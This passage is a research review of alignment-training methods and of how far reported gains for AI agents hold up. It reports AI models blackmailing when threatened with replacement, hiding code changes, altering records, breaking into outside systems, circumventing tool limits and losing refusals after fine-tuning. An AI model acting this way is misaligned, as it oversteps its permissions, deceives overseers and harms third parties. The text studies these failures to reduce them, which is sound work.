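The third remedy uses documents instead of conversations. Before chat training, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on synthetic documents about the constitution, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and on stories about AIs that behave well. A large, carefully built mix lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The table uses a different measure, so this remedy is hard to compare with the one reported there. Adding about 12,000 stories, many of them about ordinary difficult conversations, reduced misbehaviour by a factor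 of 1.3 to 3 compared with the documents alone. When the researchers rewrote documents as questions and answers, the model learned the facts in them less well.

For the fourth remedy, Kutasov and colleagues took chats in which a user makes a harmful request, added descriptions of tools, and made the system prompts longer and more varied. They left the requests unchanged, and the tools were of no use in answering them. During reinforcement learning, a model trained on a mix including these chats improved faster on the misalignment tests than one trained on the plain versions alone. They call the reduction in misalignment "substantial" in their introduction but "small but significant" in their results. Because they changed the tools and the system prompts together, the experiment can't separate the two effects.

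### Which gains held on separate audits

A model that does well on scenarios resembling its training may have learned little about other situations. Kutasov and colleagues therefore also used Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which tests for a much wider range of misconduct.

Training on examples close to the test lowered the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in this assessment. Anthropic saw the same pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that was trained on such examples. It almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. A developer who trains this way also loses a warning, because the test no longer detects a problem that persists elsewhere.

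The model trained on advice scored best overall for misbehaviour on an older version of the assessment. The documents also helped on a lightweight version, and their benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning in a small Claude model. The reported gain from adding tool descriptions is only on the misalignment tests.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (*Model Spec Midtraining*, 2026) found a similar effect in open-weight models. They trained two Qwen models on documents explaining a set of principles, then on conversations with a single user message and reply. In the test, the model worked as a company's email agent and found out, while using its tools, that the company might replace it. The misalignment rate fell from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. When the models were trained on the conversations alone, even with the model's reasoning included, the rates were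 48% and 14%.

The documents seem to help because a model can learn different lessons from the same examples of good behaviour. In a toy experiment, Li and colleagues trained one copy of a Llama model on documents that explained preferences for certain cheeses by affordability, and another on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on the same chats expressing those preferences. Afterwards, the first copy favoured cheaper options in art and transport, while the second favoured pro-American political positions. The documents aren't always necessary, though, as Qwen3-32B's misalignment rate came close to zero without them when it was trained on up to 80,000 conversations that included reasoning.

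Training can also reduce other kinds of misconduct, and the improvement can carry over to longer conversations. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 designed training methods against ten failures, including deception and flattery of the user. The best methods also reduced these failures on a benchmark the agents had not used and in multi-turn audits. Each agent worked on one failure at a time and could measure its progress on public benchmarks, which is easier than preventing misconduct that nobody has anticipated.

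### Harmless tasks that weaken refusals

Training on agent tasks can make a model's conduct less safe even when every task is harmless. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned chat models on recorded solutions to harmless web or programming tasks. They measured how many ordinary tasks the models completed and how they responded to harmful ones. The table shows the percentages before and after training for seven combinations of model and skill.

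| Model and skill | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, web | 2.4 → 22.4 | 23.8 → 61.9 | 31.8 → 7.9 |
| GLM-4 9B, web | 5.5 → 17.0 | 27.0 → 54.0 | 3.2 → 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, web | 3.0 → 7.3 | 14.3 → 57.1 | 3.2 → 12.7 |
| GLM-4 9B, code | 22.6 → 72.6 | 63.3 → 72.4 | 13.7 → 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, code | 70.2 → 85.5 | 58.3 → 86.0 | 6.0 → 3.1 |
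| GPT-4o-mini, code | 41.1 → 70.2 | 30.1 → 42.0 | 40.1 → 37.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 50.8 → 83.9 | 50.2 → 77.8 | 19.9 → 3.2 |

Harmful completions rose in every row, sometimes because the model had become more capable rather than more willing. Before training, the Qwen web agent refused only 3% of harmful tasks and completed 14%, so it must have attempted most of the others and failed. Training made it better at both harmful and harmless tasks, and its refusals rose. Llama's web agent and Gemini's programming agent are clearer cases of lost safety, since both refused far less often after training.

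Hahm and colleagues propose a remedy that does not change the trained model. A program begins each of the agent's replies with a short piece of text that makes the agent more likely to refuse harmful requests. To find this text, a strong language model suggests five candidates in each of 20 rounds. The program tests them on harmful and ordinary tasks, and the best ones guide the next round. Refusals of harmful tasks rose by an average of 68.3% for web agents and 44.6% for programming agents, while success on ordinary tasks fell by 1.8%. The wording matters because a blunt opening such as "I can't" made the Llama web agent refuse every harmful task but cut its success on ordinary ones from 22.4% to 10.3%.

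### Search training and hidden damage

Reinforcement learning can do similar harm without visibly changing how a model behaves in ordinary use. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion parameters to answer factual questions by searching. The questions were harmless, and the models were rewarded for correct answers and proper formatting.

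The trained models scored within one point of the original chat models on refusal when given harmful requests in the normal way. They often turned a request into a safer search, for example by looking up the legal consequences of a crime instead of how to commit it. The trained Llama model did this less reliably and still produced harmful queries in 57% of cases when it could search the web.

The difference was much larger under a special test condition, where the safety score for search queries was up to 69.6% lower in the trained models than in the originals. The trained models also tended to keep making harmful searches. The effect appeared in both model families, at all four sizes and with both training algorithms. However, Yang and colleagues trained each configuration only once. Their requests were also single sentences, so the study doesn't cover harmful tasks that unfold over a long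 conversation.

They attribute the damage to a conflict between two kinds of training. Chat training teaches a model to steer harmful requests in a safer direction, while search training rewards queries that closely match what the user asked. As training continued, the models answered more questions correctly but searched less safely. GRPO did more damage than the other algorithm, perhaps because it gives every token in a successful attempt the same credit. Poolside's coding agents likewise lost a behaviour that the reward didn't preserve when they began to ignore the system message during reinforcement learning.

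Yang and colleagues protect it by adding a penalty to the reward. While a model reads and writes, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers compared these numbers at the start of harmful and safer searches in the original model, which gave them a direction associated with harmful searches. During reinforcement learning, the reward becomes

r = r_task − λ × max(0, h · d)

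where r_task is the usual reward, h is the original model's internal state at the start of the search, and d is the harmful direction. The product h · d is larger the more closely the two align, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the main experiment λ was 16. Among the harmless training queries that fell on the harmful side, the average alignment was about 0.04, which gives a penalty of 0.64. If a correct answer earns 1, such a query reduces the reward to 0.36, so the model has an incentive to phrase its searches differently.

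The penalty brought search safety back to the level of the original chat models with little loss of accuracy. It required no harmful training examples and added only 0.3% to the computation. A penalty based on a random direction did not have this benefit. But the original level is not very high, since the original Qwen and Llama models scored only 36 and 28 out of 100 for search safety in a related experiment with 271 harmful requests. Yang and colleagues also tested the repaired models only under the condition that had exposed the problem, so the models might still be unsafe under other conditions.

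### Conduct outside the original tests

Anthropic's newer models still misbehave in ways that its earlier tests didn't cover. In case studies from July 2026, Anthropic described frontier models altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a person who was acting on the model's behalf. By then, the company had made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests.

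More serious failures occurred in cybersecurity exercises that a misconfiguration had connected to the real internet. In four incidents, Claude models broke into outside systems while trying to complete assigned tasks. In September 2026, Anthropic attributed this to recklessness and to "biased reasoning", in which the model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing. Its pre-release audits had not revealed misconduct this severe. Kutasov and colleagues write that Anthropic has used their techniques in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, so two of the models involved, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5, were presumably trained with them.

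The investigation also found some evidence that broader alignment training helps. Anthropic built 12 new scenarios to provoke biased reasoning and scored models from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged about 1.7 and 1.6, although Anthropic was not tracking this behaviour when it trained them. In a separate experiment, adding more alignment tasks to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning in these scenarios. Anthropic found no single cause of the original problem.

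Training on flawed tasks can make a model's conduct less safe. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged cheating, and the resulting model attacked an outside service in 38% of simulated exercises. None of the eight production models in the same comparison did so.

Milder misconduct also occurred in evaluations and everyday internal work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its web tool. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the practical impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents. The paper describes these examples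 without a controlled comparison, so they don't show how often Claude would have acted this way without its alignment training.

The advice data address almost the same temptation, since they show users who could reach a reasonable goal by getting around a rule. Giving good advice about restrictions evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will respect them when they block its own task. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The results of Kutasov and colleagues are compatible with this, since their first remedy failed in this way. Their more successful remedies carried over to a wider set of tests, but these were still simulations that Anthropic had designed.

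### Turns, variety and reasons

The successful remedies didn't use multi-turn data. The advice examples and the conversations used by Li and colleagues each consist of one message and one reply, and the documents contain no turns at all. The descriptions of tools helped even though the model never needed to use the tools. Better conduct on these tests therefore doesn't require multi-turn alignment data. Such data could still add a benefit, but none of the experiments tested this by comparing the same lessons in single-turn and multi-turn form.

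Some direct evidence supports varying the training data. Adding tools and more varied system prompts to the same requests helped slightly, and training on more alignment tasks reduced biased reasoning. By contrast, training on thousands of similar scenarios improved the test score but not conduct elsewhere.

The largest measured effects came from the reasons given in the replies. When the scenarios closely resembled the test, replies with ethical reasoning lowered the rate of harmful actions from 15% to 3%. In the advice data, rewriting the replies to fit the constitution lowered the rate from 19% to about 1%. The constitution that supplies the reasons covers many kinds of situation, so variety and good reasons go together in practice.

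Training examples of long tasks may matter more for misconduct that develops slowly. The runs in the cybersecurity incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions on its intended target before turning to a real company with a similar name. A single exchange about an ethical dilemma gives a model no practice in stopping after that much failed effort.

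## How far can the reported gains be trusted?

Most of the gains described so far are differences between test scores before and after training. Scores on long tasks also change for reasons unrelated to training, such as how the agent's instructions are worded or which model plays the customer. These effects are too small to explain the largest gains, but they could explain many of the smaller ones. Researchers have also rarely checked whether an agent that succeeds more often is more consistent.

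### How scores move without training

Liu and colleagues, who compared single-turn with multi-turn training data, also measured how much BFCL scores depend on how the test is run. They ran five Qwen and Llama models with ten random seeds each. Single-turn scores hardly changed between seeds, but multi-turn scores varied more, because a small early difference can lead to different tool calls later. The table compares the effect of the seed with three other effects and with the gain from reinforcement learning (RL).

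| Change | Effect on multi-turn BFCL score, in points |
|---|---|
| Different random seed | Up to about 3 |
| History sent as separate messages, not pasted into one user message | +6 to 8 |
| Model's earlier reasoning kept in the history | +2 to 5 |
| A few multi-turn instructions added to the system prompt (Qwen3-4B) | +14.5 |
| RL, compared with the untrained model using the better prompt (Qwen3-4B) | +2.2 |

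Only the last row involves training. A few sentences added to the prompt account for most of the 16.7-point difference between the trained model and the untrained one under the default prompt. If Liu and colleagues had compared only those two, they could have credited RL with the full difference.

Training on DiGiT-TC's synthetic conversations improved an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score by 26 points. This is larger than any effect in the table, although a better prompt might have produced part of the gain.

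Single requests give steadier results. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, gave 150 single-turn BFCL items to two Llama models and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with the temperature at 0. Over ten repeats, the result changed at least once on one item for the smaller Llama, three for the larger one and four for Gemini. The researchers then made four harmless changes to the user's message, such as putting labels around it. Each model's average score stayed within about two points, but between any two wordings, 2 to 33 of 750 matched attempts ended differently.

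The audit reports 11 to 58 times as much variation from rewording as from rerunning. This ratio is misleading because it divides the spread of individual results by the spread of average scores. The appendix also gives the spread of individual results for reruns, and with those figures the ratio is about 1 for the larger Llama model, 1.7 for Gemini and between 4 and 5 for the smaller Llama. Rewording still matters for two of the three models, but far less than the reported ratio suggests.

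Setting the temperature to 0 does less to make results repeatable in long conversations. *VitaBench* (2025), from Meituan's LongCat team, tested agents on food delivery, shopping and travel tasks of 50 to 100 turns and found that small differences grew into different conversations even at temperature 0. Averaging four runs cut the squared error of a score by 77.5% compared with a single run, close to the 75% expected from averaging four independent results.

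### When a language model plays the customer

Simulated users sometimes reply as if they were the assistant. Liu and colleagues noticed this with their simulated user and had to add a sentence telling it not to. Simulated customers are also easier to deal with than real ones, which is a subtler problem.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared simulated customers with people by having 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% of people's messages. Simulated customers also tended to give all the details at once and were less likely to complain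 when something went wrong.

*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) notes that real people often abandon a task when they are confused or stop trusting the agent, whereas a simulated user carries on and may let the agent eventually succeed.

The choice of simulated user can affect an agent's score as much as a good training method. Jain and Sandhu (2026, *UserProxyBench*) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent over 375 tasks and changed only the simulated user. This changed the average reward by 15.2 points. In 24.4% of successful conversations, the simulated user had broken its instructions, usually by giving information before the agent asked for it. These violations barely affected the reward, but the agent made about one fewer tool call on average in those conversations, so it passed without doing some of the work the task was meant to test.

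Other checks of simulated users are more reassuring. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a GPT-5.5 agent's scores had a standard deviation of only about two points across the different models used to simulate the user, and reviewers judged 4 of 312 simulated replies to be wrong. *VitaBench*'s developers attributed 9.2% of the failures they analysed to the simulated user. But a low error rate doesn't show that simulated users behave realistically, because a correct reply can still be clearer and more patient than a real customer's.

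An easy simulated customer doesn't by itself invalidate a comparison, since the trained and untrained agents both benefit. The greater danger is that the agent adapts to how the simulator behaves. An airline agent trained with customers who always volunteer their booking number may never learn to ask for one, and a test with similar customers won't reveal this. FACA runs this risk in two ways, because its simulated customer supplies both the conversation and part of the reward.

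The automatic scores may also be inaccurate. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people judged 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures to be successful. They judged 33% of those it marked as successes to be failures or only partial successes. Both the scores and the human judgments can be wrong, because some of the test's tasks are faulty and a customer can't see whether the agent changed the correct record.

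Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the agents still rank in the same order. Their participants were paid to play a role, so even this check is less realistic than observing customers with real bookings.

### Are the gains in reliability?

Training studies rarely report pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at a task. APIGen-MT and AutoInteract do report it, but the FACA and BudgetMix results described earlier don't include it.

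Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running every task five times. Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench but hardly at all on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that require web browsing and work with files. The newest models were better at judging their own chances of success and broke fewer safety rules, but consistency had improved little. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and many still did worse when given the same instructions in different words.

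Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. This is less surprising given that their measure rewards consistent failure as well as consistent success. If an agent's success rate on every task rises from 10% to 50%, its consistency score falls from 0.64 to 0, while its pass^4 rises from 0.0001 to about 0.06. A weak model can therefore get a higher consistency score than a stronger one that a user would rightly prefer. The τ-bench results also rest on only 26 tasks, because Rabanser and colleagues excluded those with known errors.

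Agents that operate a computer through its screen can solve many more tasks occasionally than consistently. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such agent, built on GPT-5, solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% in all ten.

To find out whether a change makes an agent more reliable, they run the same tasks several times before and after it and compare the results task by task. McNemar's test uses only the tasks whose status changes. If b is the number of tasks the agent solves every time only after the change, and c the number it solved every time only before, the test statistic is

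χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If the change had no effect, a χ² above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. In AutoInteract, an agent trained on the full data solved 12 repository tasks in both runs, and one trained without the user models solved 9. In the most favourable case, the 12 include all of the 9, so the first agent solved 3 tasks that the second did not (b = 3), the second solved none that the first did not (c = 0), and χ² is only 3. An exact calculation, which is better suited to such small numbers, gives a 25% chance of a difference at least this large if the user models had no effect.

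McNemar's test does not count an improvement from one success in three attempts to two. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues therefore add the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks tasks by how much their number of successes changed, then adds up the ranks of those that improved. An unusually high total is evidence that the agent succeeds more often, even if it has become fully reliable on few tasks.

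They used these tests on changes that involve no training. The table shows pass^3, in percent.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4 | 61.2 | 35.7 |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6 | 67.3 | 38.2 |
| Up to five retries, told only that the attempt failed | 55.7 | 66.8 | 49.6 |
| Up to five retries, with an explanation of what was wrong | 63.2 | 70.6 | 63.4 |

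Clearer instructions added 12 points for GPT-5 and 6 for Claude. For Kimi, the number of tasks it completed on every attempt didn't rise significantly, but the number of successes per task did. The researchers took the clarifications from the test's grading program, so part of the apparent unreliability came from instructions with more than one reasonable reading. Training on similar tasks could raise pass^k partly by teaching an agent which reading the grader accepts.

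Removing the randomness did not make every model more reliable. With temperature 0 and other controls, pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for one small open model and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a third.

### From small models to the strongest systems

Most of the controlled training experiments used models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and the effect of model size is hard to predict. Larger models gained more from FACA and, on unseen tasks, from *AgentTuning*'s trajectories, but AutoInteract improved single-turn programming only in the smaller of its two models.

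Covariate shift and the difficulty of credit assignment also affect large models. But a stronger model makes fewer mistakes, may already be able to recover from them, and has probably been trained on many agent tasks. The small-model experiments are therefore better evidence of which of two methods works better than of how much either would improve a leading system.

Language-model agents have improved greatly on long tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks this with a measure called the time horizon, which rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's original results showed the horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November 2026, METR's researchers reported that public models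 were still improving rapidly at tasks relevant to AI research (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

The hours measure how long a skilled person needs for a task, not how long the model takes. According to foxphilip's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, researchers record how long skilled people need for each task, estimate how a model's chance of success changes with that length, and find the length at which the chance is 50%. An agent that regularly lost its way after a few dozen steps could hardly complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person almost two working days, so the doubts about individual training studies are no reason to doubt that agents have become far better at long tasks.

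The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the exact number of hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if the human times had a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people.

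### Why a time horizon doesn't measure consistency

A steady agent and an erratic one can have the same time horizon, just as they can have the same average success rate. On 14.5-hour tasks, an agent that always solves the same half of them has a pass^4 of 0.5, while one that solves each task half the time has a pass^4 of about 0.06.

Raising the threshold to 80% gives Claude Opus 4.6 a much shorter horizon of about one hour. If the model had a constant chance of error per hour of work, its 80% horizon would be about 4.7 hours. The larger drop suggests that tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty for the model. So even the 80% figure depends on the mix of tasks as well as the model's consistency, and only repeated attempts at the same task can separate the two.

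Progress also varies with the kind of work. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such work because no program can check the result.

Outsiders can't tell how much of the rise in time horizons came from multi-turn training data. Between one model and the next, a developer may also change the model's size, its original training text, its RL tasks and the software that runs it as an agent. To isolate the effect of multi-turn data, the developer would have to train another version without those data and publish the comparison. Even researchers with unusual access face limits on what they can publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026),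 which asks how much AI speeds up the company's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster.

### A checklist for reading a claimed gain

- Did the model get the same instructions, history format and tools before and after training, and did the researchers try to improve the instructions first?
- How many times did they repeat the training, as well as the test? Testing one trained model ten times doesn't show whether another training run would have turned out the same.
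- Does the comparison change only the ingredient that gets the credit, with the amount and quality of the other data held equal?
- Do the test tasks share tools, policies or scenarios with the training data?
- Who played the user, and does the gain survive a different simulator or a sample of real people?
- Did the agent succeed more often on every repeat of the same task, or only on average?
- How capable was the model before training, and had its developer already trained it on similar tasks?
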